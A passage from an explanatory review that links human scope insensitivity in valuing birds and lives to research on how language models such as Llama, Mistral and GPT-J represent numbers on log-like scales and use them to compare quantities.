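A percentage includes a point of comparison, so "6 out of 6" is plainly the best possible result, while "6" could be many or few. In ten experiments with 9,187 participants, Erlandsson found that the proportion rescued was the easiest attribute to evaluate separately. In some cases two projects saved equally many people, and in others the project with the more appealing feature saved fewer, such as 4 out of 4 patients instead of 6 out of 100. Participants did not prefer saving fewer identified patients over more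 unidentified ones, although many experiments had suggested that people are strongly drawn to help identified victims.

The difficulty of judging a number on its own can explain why flattening weakens in joint evaluation, but not what people base their answers on when they have no comparison. There are several possible explanations for that.

### Compressed numbers as an explanation

The bird payments rise too little to fit even a logarithmic curve, which counts against the simplest account, that people value 200,000 birds little more than 2,000 because the two numbers feel close together. If value grew as the logarithm of the number of birds, with one bird as the zero point, a payment of 80 dollars for 2,000 birds would rise to about 128 dollars for 200,000, not 88. A different zero point could reduce the gap, but then much of the explanation would depend on the choice of zero point.

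In the experiments on war deaths, the exponent rose from 0.32 to 0.99, making judgments almost proportional to the number of deaths, when people saw the same casualties as deaths per day instead of deaths per war. If the wars lasted equally long, a fixed power scale can't explain this change, because dividing every toll by the same number of days leaves the exponent unchanged. People seem to have judged the daily figures by a different standard.

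If compressed number representations cause scope insensitivity, people with a sharper sense of number might value lives more nearly in proportion to how many there are, but there is little direct evidence. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* found that people who prefer saving 10 out of 10 lives to saving 11 out of 100 do worse on tests of numeracy and of cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a tempting first answer. But those tests measure skill with figures and careful thinking, not the spacing or precision of a mental number line. Ellen Peters and colleagues came closer in 2008 by estimating precision from how quickly people compared numbers. People with more precise representations were more likely to choose an option with a larger proportional but smaller absolute difference. A sharper sense of number may therefore lead people to give more weight to proportions without necessarily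 helping them add up lives.

### Images, moral satisfaction and remembered disasters

Kahneman, Ritov and David Schkade proposed that people judge such questions by a prototype, a single typical image. Someone who reads about the ponds pictures one exhausted bird with oil-soaked feathers and offers money according to how the picture makes them feel. The picture is the same for 2,000 birds and for 200,000, so the offer barely changes. This explanation fits the bird survey well but does less to explain the refugee camps, where ratings differ even though the typical victim is also the same.

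Another proposal is that people pay for moral satisfaction, the sense of having done their share. How much they pay then depends on the cause and their finances, not on how much good the money does. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28 percent more to protect all 57 of the states' wilderness areas than to protect one. People relying on a prototype image would give much the same answers, so this result doesn't favor either explanation. Moral satisfaction explains the foundation experiment less naturally, because the students were spending someone else's imaginary money and had to say how many lives would justify the grant.

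Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara (2009) traced the flattening to the disasters that people remember. *Searching Choices* explains that, in their account, a person who hears a death toll compares it with a sample of tolls recalled from the news or from conversation. The shock equals the proportion of those tolls that the new one matches or exceeds. Suppose someone remembers tolls of 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 60, 300 and 5,000. The shock is then 60 percent for a toll of 10, 80 percent for a toll of 100, and 90 percent for a toll of 1,000. The curve flattens because small disasters are far more common than large ones.

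This resembles the efficient-coding argument for a compressed number scale, except that only the frequency of death tolls matters here, not the frequency of numbers in general. A person could therefore picture numbers on an even scale and still respond less and less to each additional death. In a summary for the British Academy, Olivola predicts that people in a country unused to mass deaths, such as Britain, would find a medium-sized disaster more shocking than people in countries where such disasters are common would, a difference that a fixed number sense would not explain.

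*The Risks We Dread* offers another explanation, specifically for fear. It proposes that dread peaks once a risk could kill about as many people as someone knows personally. Participants said how many deaths would cause each of five levels of fear, and the median answers in one experiment were 1, 5, 10, 25 and 100. Their median social circle was 77 people. This proposal would explain a ceiling near 100 deaths, but it cannot explain why people distinguish so poorly between 2,000 birds and 200,000.

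No single explanation covers all of these results. A compressed number sense may contribute when people judge quickly and without a comparison, but the evidence that it is the main cause is weak. The effects of wording and side-by-side presentation suggest that much of the scope insensitivity arises after people have understood the number, when they turn it into a feeling or a sum of money.

### Do good surveys pass the test?

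Many survey economists never accepted the bird survey as a fair test of their method. Carson and other defenders argue that well-built surveys usually pass scope tests, in which people must offer significantly more for a larger amount of the good. They blame failures on vague descriptions, unconvincing scenarios or careless interviewing. Mall shoppers filled in the bird questionnaire by themselves in 10 to 12 minutes. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), by contrast, reports a large survey of a national sample of US households for the Exxon Valdez case.

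Desvousges and colleagues defended their sample of shoppers by saying they wanted to compare versions of the survey, not estimate what Americans as a whole would pay. Random assignment made the three groups similar, and the team had tested drafts on 199 people. These are good answers to the complaint that shoppers were unrepresentative, but they do not show that a longer interview with a more vivid account of the birds would also have failed to get people to offer more money to save more birds.

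Passing such a test may also prove little. The weak test requires only that more of a good never be worth less, and in practice researchers check whether payments rise by a statistically significant amount. In one of their models, Desvousges and colleagues estimated mean payments of 59 dollars for 2,000 birds and 71 dollars for 200,000. They calculated that this difference would have been significant with about 1,000 respondents per version, so the same answers would have passed even though people were offering 20 percent more for 100 times as many birds.

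Critics therefore want a strong test, which requires the parts to add up to the whole. It follows from the definition of willingness to pay. As the review *Contingent Valuation* explains, this is the amount a person could give up for an improvement and end up exactly as well off as before. Let U(Y, Q) be the wellbeing of a household with income Y and an amount Q of the good. If the household would pay a for part A, and then b for part B once it has A and has paid for it, then

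U(Y, 0) = U(Y − a, A) = U(Y − a − b, A + B)

The household is as well off at the end as at the start, so it should be willing to pay exactly a + b for both parts.

Suppose a household would pay 80 dollars for nets to protect 2,000 birds and 88 dollars for nets to protect 200,000. Once it has paid for the first 2,000, it should offer 8 dollars to protect the remaining 198,000. If it offers 75 dollars instead, it would pay 155 dollars in two steps for the same protection it valued at 88 dollars, so at least one of its answers does not measure what it would give up.

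A household can pass the strong test with a very flat curve, provided its answers for later parts are correspondingly small. For example, if it values 100 units at 10 and the first 10 units at 3.2, it passes by valuing the other 90 at 6.8. The household fails if it values each part as though it came first.

Economists still dispute how to run this test and interpret its results. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train reported in 2015 that survey answers failed it. John Whitehead criticised their analysis, and they replied with a list of 12 mistakes they said he had made. Whitehead (2024) accepts one but argues that correcting it leaves his conclusions unchanged, and that most of the other 11 are standard practice in the field.

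### When a flattening curve is a mistake

The diminishing value of money limits what people can offer for birds or lives, because each further dollar they give up matters more to them than the last. But this effect is too small to explain the bird survey. Suppose a household with an income of 40,000 dollars values every bird equally and gets satisfaction in proportion to the logarithm of its income. If it would pay 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds, it should pay about 7,300 dollars to save 200,000. That is somewhat less than the proportional 8,000 dollars but far more than the 88 dollars in the survey.

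A respondent could have a better reason for a flat answer. Someone who cares about the survival of waterfowl populations, rather than about each bird, may see little difference between losing 0.025 percent of the flyway's birds and losing 2 percent. Each respondent also answered only one question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The three averages show that the group's answers do not fit a fixed value per bird, but not whether any particular respondent valued birds that way.

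Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues defend the proportional standard for human lives, under which "a life is a life" in most circumstances. The value of saving someone then does not depend on how many others remain in danger. One argument for this standard is that a person has as much to lose when a disaster threatens a thousand others as when it threatens nobody else. Another is that if each additional life adds less value, the total depends on how rescues are grouped. For example, if the value of a rescue is the square root of the number saved, one rescue of 1,000 people is worth 31.6, while ten rescues of 100 people are worth 10 each, or 100 in all. An official who approved the ten rescues separately could spend about three times as much to save the same people as one who approved them together.

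The standard allows for cases where the people left behind affect the outcome. In a crowded camp, a shortage of clean water might cause riots or reinfect those already treated, and an official could then reasonably prefer the smaller camp. The students do not seem to have had this in mind. Of the 54 in the original comparison, only one mentioned riots and seven mentioned contagion, some of them as a reason to prefer the larger camp.

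Taurek held that deaths do not add up to a combined loss, because each person loses only their own life. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed a common reply, which starts with one person in danger on each side, so that their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the second person has made no difference to the decision. To give the extra life any weight, the rescuer must save the two. This supports saving the larger number but not valuing it in proportion, since saving more people is better whenever value rises with the number saved, however slowly. Someone who accepts this argument but rejects adding up lives could therefore fail the strong test without making a mistake.

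The weak test is harder to reject when the larger rescue includes everyone in the smaller one. Saving eight children is at least as good as saving just one of them, because that child lives either way and the other seven are saved too. This reasoning doesn't require adding up losses across people, so compassion fade, where it occurs, is a mistake even on views that reject adding up lives. A value curve that rises too slowly is a mistake only if lives do add up.

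## How numbers are arranged inside language models

A hidden state has thousands of entries, so it can hold several arrangements of the same numbers at once. One direction might run from small numbers to large ones, while another separates odd numbers from even ones. Researchers have described these arrangements as a log-like line, values that a linear probe can read, a circle for each digit, a helix, and a blend of size and spelling. These descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because each method picks out a different part of the hidden state.

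### Spacing on the main axis

AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, looked for something like the human mental number line in six models. Their prompts had the form "a=a, b=b, c=c, x=", with numbers in place of the letters. They recorded the hidden state at the last equals sign, where the model is about to repeat x. The numbers came from groups around the powers of ten, such as 81 to 120 and 981 to 1,020. They used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the hidden states varied most (the main axis) and to give each number a position on it. For each model, they reported the layer in which this axis accounted for the largest share of the variation.

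To measure the spacing, they averaged the positions in each group. If x_i is the average position of the group around 10^i, they chose α and β to make this as nearly true as possible:

x_(i+1) − x_i = α × β^i

Each gap is then β times as long as the one before, and β is the scaling index. On a proportional scale, the gaps between 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 are 90, 900 and 9,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale the gaps are equal and β is 1. If the position of n is n^b, the gap is

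10^(b(i+1)) − 10^(bi) = (10^b − 1) × 10^(bi)

Each gap is 10^b times the one before, so β = 10^b and the compression exponent b is log10(β). A square-root scale, for example, has an index β of about 3.2. If the index is below 1, the gaps shrink, b is negative, and the scale is more compressed than a logarithmic one.

The table gives their results for the main axis and for a second axis, which they chose by a supervised method. "Order" is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the axis puts all the numbers in the right order.

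| Model | Main axis: order | β | b | Supervised axis: order | β | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | −0.08 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | −0.27 | 0.78 | 4.65 | 0.67 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 14.87 | 1.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 1.93 | 0.29 |

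On Mistral's main axis, the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is only about 10 percent longer than the gap from 10 to 100. If length were proportional to numerical difference, it would be 100 times as long. In Pythia, each gap between successive powers of ten is about half as long as the one before. If that pattern continued indefinitely, every number above 10 would fit into a stretch 2.2 times as long as the gap from 10 to 100.

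Llama-3.1-8B has an index close to 1, but its main axis barely puts the numbers in order, so the spacing on that axis means little. The supervised method found a well-ordered axis a few layers later in the same model. The model's hidden states therefore contain a number line, but it is not the direction of greatest variation in the selected layer. Even in the other models, the main axis accounts for only 31 to 60 percent of the variation between hidden states.

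### Choosing the axis changes the spacing

The supervised method, partial least squares, finds the direction along which positions vary most closely with the numbers themselves. Because the largest numbers dominate that calculation, it favours directions that spread those numbers far apart. The index rose in all six models. It roughly doubled in GPT-2 Large, and in Mistral it went from 1.05, which is almost exactly logarithmic, to 14.87. The higher Mistral figure has a standard deviation of 8.28, so it is compatible with a proportional scale.

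AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that the supervised method distorts the spacing and that the main axis shows the true geometry. But the main axis is just the direction with the most variation, and later layers don't necessarily use it. If values along a less prominent direction are nearly proportional to the numbers they represent, a model could use that direction to estimate how many lives are at stake.

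### The effect of a number's length

Longer numbers usually take more tokens. This is a serious problem when numbers are grouped around powers of ten, because the average number of digits rises by almost exactly one from each group to the next. A model that represented only the number of digits would therefore produce equal gaps between groups, an index of about 1 and a nearly correct order.

To check for this, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with random strings of letters of matching lengths. In every model, the main axis accounted for less of the variation between strings (16 to 24 percent) than between numbers. In GPT-2 Large, the strings were barely in order along this axis, with a correlation of 0.11. In Pythia, however, the strings had a correlation of 0.89 and an index of 0.53, close to the 0.94 and 0.54 for numbers. In Mistral, the strings had a correlation of 0.89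 and an index of 0.60. Length alone could therefore produce much of the compressed line in Pythia and Mistral.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* measured how the number of digits affects distances between hidden states, using the numbers 4 to 20 and 70 to 130. In all six models, a logarithmic scale fitted the distances better with a fixed jump added wherever the number of digits changes. Adding the jump raised the correlation with the measured distances by 0.02 to 0.09 around 10 and by 0.16 to 0.48 around 100. Adding one at 15 or 150 made little difference. Llama 3 showed the jump at 10 even though "9" and "10" are both single tokens in that model, so the jump does not require a change in the number of tokens.

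Such jumps can make a scale look logarithmic when it isn't. If numbers of each length get an equal stretch of the line and are evenly spaced within it, then 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally far apart, just as on a logarithmic scale. But the halfway point between 10 and 100 is 55, compared with about 32 on a logarithmic scale. Averages taken only around powers of ten can't distinguish the two scales. Using measurements that include the numbers in between, Cacioli found that log size explained 55 to 63 percent of the variation in distances and digit count explained 8 to 15 percent, which suggests that length alone doesn't account for the spacing.

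### What "linearly" means

The probes in Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, were trained to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, so logarithms are what they output. "Linearly" describes how the probes map hidden states to those logarithms. The title therefore doesn't necessarily contradict a log-like scale, though both AlQuabeh and colleagues and Cacioli treat the paper as evidence for a linear one.

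Zhu and colleagues gave two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and used linear probes to estimate the numbers from the models' internal activations. The probes' predictions correlated strongly with the true logarithms at every layer, but fewer than half came within 1 percent of the actual number. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, the predictions formed bands according to the number of digits, but by layer 10 they were close to the correct values. Small neural networks, which can also detect nonlinear patterns, did no better than the linear probes.

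Using logarithms was practical because the numbers ranged from 10 to almost 10 billion, and the largest would dominate the errors of a probe trained on the raw values. But success with logarithms doesn't show that values proportional to the numbers can't also be read from the model. If a hidden state held the three digits of a number in separate entries, a probe with weights of 100, 10 and 1 would recover the number itself, and one with other weights would give a rough logarithm.

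*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* also trained probes to predict the logarithms of numbers, in both ordinary and scientific notation. In Mistral-7B, the best probe had a median error of 2.3 percent on artificial prompts and 19 percent on scientific papers. Probes trained on one notation worked much less well on the other, explaining 56 percent of the variation one way and 34 percent the other way. A direction that tracks size in one kind of text may therefore track it poorly in another.

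Zhu and colleagues used patching to test what information Mistral-7B uses when it adds. They ran 5678 + 1234, then replaced the hidden states, one digit position at a time, with those from a run where the first number was 9999. Replacing the state at the "8" changed the answer from 6912 to 6913, as if the first number were 5679. A probe could read all of 9999 from the copied state, but only its last digit affected the sum.

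In another test, they pushed the states in six middle layers along the probe's direction for the answer. The model gave a larger answer 73 percent of the time. In one example, the answer went from 6,455 to 12,515. The direction therefore affects the output, but the test was lenient because any larger number counted as a success.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A noisy sense of the total would more often produce answers that were off by 1 or 2. They proposed that models represent each digit separately, as a point on a circle. For a digit t, the point is

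(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Neighboring digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle, and 9 is next to 0. A set of these circles, one for each digit position, has no single direction along which numbers get larger. On the circle for the hundreds digit, for example, 100 is as far from 300 as it is from 900.

Probes trained on 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 recovered every digit for 91 percent of the other 200 in Llama 3 8B and 92 percent in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Probes that treated the whole number as one position on a circle of 2,000 were right less than 1 percent of the time. This is evidence against a precise circular code for the whole value, but the models could still represent approximate size along a line.

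Levy and Geva also moved one digit of a number to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325, and had Llama 3 8B add zero to the result. The model gave exactly the intended number 10 to 15 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing, and came close in about half of the trials. The model evidently uses the circles, though the many failures suggest it also has other information about the number.

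### A line combined with circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined circles with a line. They studied the numbers 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and modelled the hidden state for a number a as a weighted mixture of these terms:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, and the one with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. The linear term a stretches the circles into a helix, like the thread of a screw. Models can add numbers on this structure by adding angles. For 27 + 45, moving 7 steps from 0 on the last-digit circle and then 5 more ends at 2, the last digit of 72.

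Researchers tested this in GPT-J by replacing a number's real hidden state with the version that the helix predicts. This raised the model's score for the correct sum by 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 for the real state. Using the circles without the line raised it by 6.83 points, so the line contributes little to addition. The helix did less well when the model had to multiply by 1.5, raising the score by 5.16 points, compared with 7.86 for the real state. The hidden states must therefore contain further structure that the model uses for that task.

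The line in the helix is evenly spaced. A number's position along GPT-J's main axis rises roughly in proportion to the number from 0 to 99, with a sharp break at 100. AlQuabeh and colleagues suggest that linear results can come from narrow ranges, because a short piece of a logarithmic curve looks straight. This is true of years, since the midpoint between 1900 and 2000 is 1950 on a linear scale and about 1949 on a logarithmic one. But it doesn't explain the GPT-J result, because the logarithmic midpoint between 1 and 99 is about 10, far from the linear midpoint of 50. The break at 100 fits better with a scale that changes when numbers gain a digit. The two studies also used different prompts and layers, which may account for some of the difference in their results.

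### Size mixed with spelling

Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, used a method that needs no access to hidden states. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. They then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was the number of single-character changes that turn one number into the other, which is 1 for 100 and 200 but 3 for 199 and 200. The other depended on the difference between the logarithms, and works out at almost exactly

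1 − (smaller number / larger number)

Together, the two distances explained an average of 73 percent of the variation in the ratings. The logarithmic distance explained 61 percent by itself, and the spelling distance 21 percent. Replacing the logarithmic distance with the plain difference between the numbers lowered the combined figure to 57 percent. Nobody trained these models on a logarithmic target for the task, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the probe studies. However, it is based on the models' answers, which may not reflect the spacing of their hidden states.

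The share explained by spelling distance depended on context. It was 31 percent when the prompt marked the numbers as text, using the programming label "str", and 16 percent when it marked them as integers. Marjieh and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. The output of the probe for logarithmic distance had a correlation of 0.92 with that distance and 0.39 with spelling distance. Some of the second correlation may arise because numbers of similar size often share digits.

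Shared digits can also affect models' decisions. The researchers told models that they needed a chemical at 785 parts per million and had test tubes at 791, the closer value, and 685, which shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube in 37 percent of such problems, Llama-3.1-70B in 11 percent and GPT-4o in 0.02 percent. With five-digit numbers, the figures were 47, 19 and 0.4 percent. Some apparent insensitivity to quantity could therefore come from shared digits, especially in weaker models.

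### Larger models and larger numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, also found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in newer and much larger models, including Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS. The same patterns appear in how often each number occurs in training text, so finding them in a model doesn't prove that it has a usable code for digits.

Fu and colleagues trained models of different designs on the same text. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, and an LSTM, an older type of network, both developed repeating patterns in how they represent numbers. Linear probes could read a number's last digit well from the transformer but did no better than chance on the LSTM. Among existing language models, probes for the last digit worked almost perfectly at sizes from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. These tests did not measure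 the spacing between numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues, and separately Cacioli, measured spacing in models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so it remains unclear whether the largest models have a similar log-like line.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested numbers from a thousand up to 10^18 in news text. Llama 3 models split these into groups of up to three digits. A probe could identify the second-to-last group from the hidden state at the last group 99 percent of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of a billion or more, and was close to zero for the group five places back. The leading digits of a very long number, which matter most for its size, are therefore the hardest to recover from the final state. This doesn't mean the model has lost them, because it can still access the earlier tokens through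 attention.

### Number words, units and facts about people

Questions about lives often write numbers as words, such as "three" or "two thousand". In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared the digits 1 to 9 with the corresponding words in four models. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states of BERT, an early language model, digits and words formed separate clusters with similar internal layouts. Such plots can distort distances, but other studies also suggest that models represent digits and words in partly similar ways. Levy and Geva report that their probes for digits also worked on number words without further training. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on nine of the ten words from "one" to "ten", and it typically identified the left-out word in five to eight cases out of ten.

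Hu and colleagues also found that the spacing depends on the task. Numbers further apart had less similar hidden states in all the tasks that involved size or order, but this would also be true if the numbers were evenly spaced. Compression produces a size effect, in which 8 and 9 are more alike than 1 and 2. Qwen2.5-Math showed this effect in sentences such as "A number bigger than two is three" but not in "A number lower than two is one". A compressed scale measured in one kind of sentence may therefore be absent in another.

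Units complicate comparisons because a model has to account for both the number and the unit. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They tested which simple formulas best predicted the models' preferences. For close calls between metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, a formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger explained 76 percent of the variation, while one based on the lengths converted to a common scale explained about 4 percent. Changing the parts of the hidden states linked to the separate number and unit differences also shifted the answers more effectively than changing those linked to the difference in converted length. The models seem to weigh the number and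 the unit separately rather than first converting the lengths to a common scale.

Language models can also associate numbers with people and places when those numbers don't appear in the prompt. AlQuabeh and colleagues asked two Llama models for the birth years of celebrities and the populations of cities and countries, and recorded the hidden state at the question mark. The supervised axis ordered birth years well in Llama-3.1-8B, with a correlation of 0.84, but not in Llama-3.2-1B, where the correlation was 0.03. For populations, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.62. The researchers consider the index unreliable when the order is this weak. The index was 0.50 for the well-ordered birth years, but this value cannot be converted into a compression exponent because the groups did not increase tenfold from one to the next.

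## Whether models use that arrangement to compare quantities

Choosing the larger of two numbers is the simplest task in which a model could use a log-like scale. If a model uses the scale for this task, its accuracy should depend on the ratio between the numbers, as people's does. Changing the model's internal representation of a number to move it along the scale should also change the answer.

In an early study, *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) recorded hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9 in six models of 110 to 140 million parameters, including BERT and GPT-2. They assumed that numbers with more similar hidden states would take longer to tell apart, and looked for the effects that psychologists find in human reaction times. Similarity fell steadily as the numbers got further apart, and a straight line explained 95 percent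 of the variation in the averages. The size effect, in which larger numbers are harder to tell apart than smaller ones the same distance apart, was strong for digits, at 84 percent, but weaker for number words, at 52 to 60 percent. When the team arranged the numbers on a single line, their positions had an average correlation of only 0.56 with the numbers' logarithms, partly because 2 lay too far from 1 and 9 too far from 8. None of the models compared any numbers, so the results don't show whether models use this arrangement to do so.

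### Log-like distances in three models

Cacioli tested both, and registered the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting data. The two main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Cacioli added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct later, so its results are exploratory. Cacioli gave the main models the 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres.

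The registered test required differences between logarithms to match the distances between hidden states better than plain differences did, in at least 9 of the later layers and for at least two of the three kinds of quantity. They did so in all 16 later layers for all three kinds, in both models. For numbers in Llama's best layers, the distances had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic differences and 0.51 to 0.69 with the plain ones. The logarithmic formula explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation, and the linear formula 14 to 32 percent. The pattern was weaker in Qwen, where the logarithmic formula explained at most 54 percent in every layer except the last. For durations, a power function fit better than the logarithm in 9 of Llama's 16 later layers, which suggests slightly less compression.

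Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, does not explain the pattern. Llama had a rank correlation of 0.95 for numbers without this tuning and 0.94 with it.

For numbers, the fitted compression exponent was near 0.01 in all three models, which makes the scale nearly logarithmic. The values may be identical because 0.01 was the lowest exponent the fitting procedure allowed. If so, the best exponent might be zero or negative, as it was on several of the main axes that AlQuabeh and colleagues measured. Curvature could also lower the fitted exponent, because it shortens long distances in a way that can look like extra compression. If the numbers lie along a bent path, the direct distance between 1 and 1,000 is much shorter than the distance along the path, while the two distances between 1 and 2 are almost the same.

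### Number frequencies in training text

Efficient coding predicts a compressed number scale if small numbers are more common than large ones. To check whether they are, Cacioli counted about 6 million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 documents from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The frequency of a number n was roughly proportional to n to the power −0.77, so a number ten times as large appeared about one-sixth as often.

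First digits were also close to Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. *Benford's Curse* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text. But a single power law does not fully describe the counts, because with an exponent of −0.77, only about 26 percent of the numbers up to 1,000 would start with 1. The power law may also fail above 1,000. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) estimated frequencies from the lengths of the vectors that a text model stores for number tokens. By that measure, numbers such as 1800 and 2000 are also common, presumably because they are years, while mid-sized numbers are rarer.

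How much compression efficient coding predicts depends on how closely resolution follows frequency. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, derive the best arrangement for a scale of fixed length. The steeper the scale is at a number, the more finely it separates that number from its neighbours. The best scale maximises the average logarithm of the steepness, weighted by frequency. Its steepness must be proportional to frequency, because otherwise shifting a little length from one number to another would raise that average. With the frequencies from OpenWebText, the predicted compression exponent is about 0.23, not 0.01. An exponent of 0.23 makes the stretch from 100 to 1,000 1.7 times as long as the stretch from 10 to 100, while an exponent of 0.01 makes it only 2 percent longer. The models appear to compress numbers considerably more than the theory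 predicts.

Cacioli considers the count close enough to the ideal, citing theoretical work in which frequencies falling as n to any power between −0.5 and −1.5 give a roughly logarithmic scale. But if resolution is proportional to frequency, a power of −0.5 gives a square-root scale, which is far from logarithmic. The counted frequencies would give an exponent of 0.01 only if resolution grew as frequency to the power 1.28, which is faster than the derivation allows. Cacioli suggests that models compress numbers so strongly because numbers must share the same 4,096 entries with everything else the models represent, but did not test this.

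Frequency alone does not seem to arrange words along a line. When Cacioli matched the 26 numbers with 26 nouns of similar frequency, the distances between the nouns reflected their meanings. Frequency does predict how much a number's hidden state varies, possibly because common numbers appear in more varied contexts. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* found rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between frequency and this variation.

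People's estimates vary more for larger numbers. In the three models studied in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026), the spread along the main axis instead shrank as the number n grew, in proportion to n raised to a power between −0.17 and −0.42, so the spread at 1,000 was between about a half and a seventh of the spread at 10. Weber's law requires the spread to stay constant on a logarithmic scale, so the noise in these models would not produce the law even though they have that scale.

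None of these studies trained models on text with altered number frequencies, so the link between frequency and compression remains a correlation.

Single neurons fit the theory only partly. Wu and colleagues examined 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, and in every model they found neurons whose activity tracked the numbers 1 to 40. Some neurons became more active or less active as the number grew, while others were most active at a particular number, like the cells that Nieder and Miller recorded in monkeys. Large models therefore represent the size of numbers too, but this experiment did not measure how those representations are spaced.

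### Choosing the larger number

Models can often compare digits exactly, which leaves few errors to analyse. Cacioli therefore mixed formats, asking for example whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. The 1,500 pairs had ratios from 1.05 to 3. The main models also compared 900 pairs of durations and 900 pairs of distances.

| Model | Numbers correct | Weber fraction | 95% interval | Durations correct | Distances correct |
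|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 78.5% | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 47.9% | 49.7% |
| Mistral | 74.8% | 0.53 | – | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen | 83.9% | 0.18 | 0.04 to 1.53 | – | – |

The ratio between two quantities predicted the accuracy of Llama and Qwen better than the difference between them did, while for Mistral the difference was the better predictor. The Weber fractions of Llama and Qwen fall within the range of 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli gives for people, but the intervals around these estimates are too wide to establish a match. At the top of Qwen's interval, one quantity would have to be two and a half times the other before the model could reliably tell them apart.

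A Weber fraction also describes Llama's answers poorly. On a logarithmic scale with constant noise, an observer with a Weber fraction of 0.2 would answer 57 percent of pairs correctly at a ratio of 1.05 and almost all at a ratio of 3. Llama's accuracy rose only from 75 to 89 percent over the same range. Noise on a number scale can hardly explain errors on quantities that differ threefold. Many of Llama's mistakes therefore probably had another cause, such as misreading a phrase or favouring one answer position.

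The answer format had a large effect on accuracy. With Cacioli's originally registered prompts, accuracy was 50 percent because the models favoured one position. Adding the labels A and B and using the models' usual chat format fixed this for most tasks. Mistral still scored 50 percent on pairs of ordinary digits, such as 47 and 83, which Cacioli interpreted as a failure to turn its number representations into answers. But both main models scored above 97 percent on the digit comparisons in the patching experiment. Mistral could evidently compare digits, and its 50 percent score was due more to the prompt than to its abilities.

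The untuned version of Llama also scored 50 percent on the mixed-format task, despite its log-like geometry. Cacioli concluded that models acquire the geometry in their initial training and the ability to use it in instruction tuning. But an untuned model may fail to follow the instruction, so this test cannot show that it is unable to compare numbers.

### Durations and distances

Both main models performed at chance on durations and distances, although their hidden states for these quantities were spaced logarithmically. The poor scores could reflect trouble with units rather than with magnitude, because the pairs mixed units, such as 200 days and one year. This weakens the evidence that a model can have the geometry without being able to use it. Cacioli found that hidden states for equal quantities in different units were less alike than those for different quantities in the same unit.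 The registered plan called for repeating the analysis with a single unit in that case, but Cacioli did not, reasoning that it would not change the overall verdict.

Some models can compare quantities given in different units. The Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models that Sasaki and colleagues tested did so accurately when the quantities were far apart. Accuracy dropped most clearly when the quantities differed by less than a factor of about 1.6. Errors clustered in pairs where the larger number had the smaller unit, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m. If Cacioli's pairs of durations were as close as the pairs of numbers, many would have fallen in or near the range where accuracy dropped most clearly.

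### When probes do better than answers

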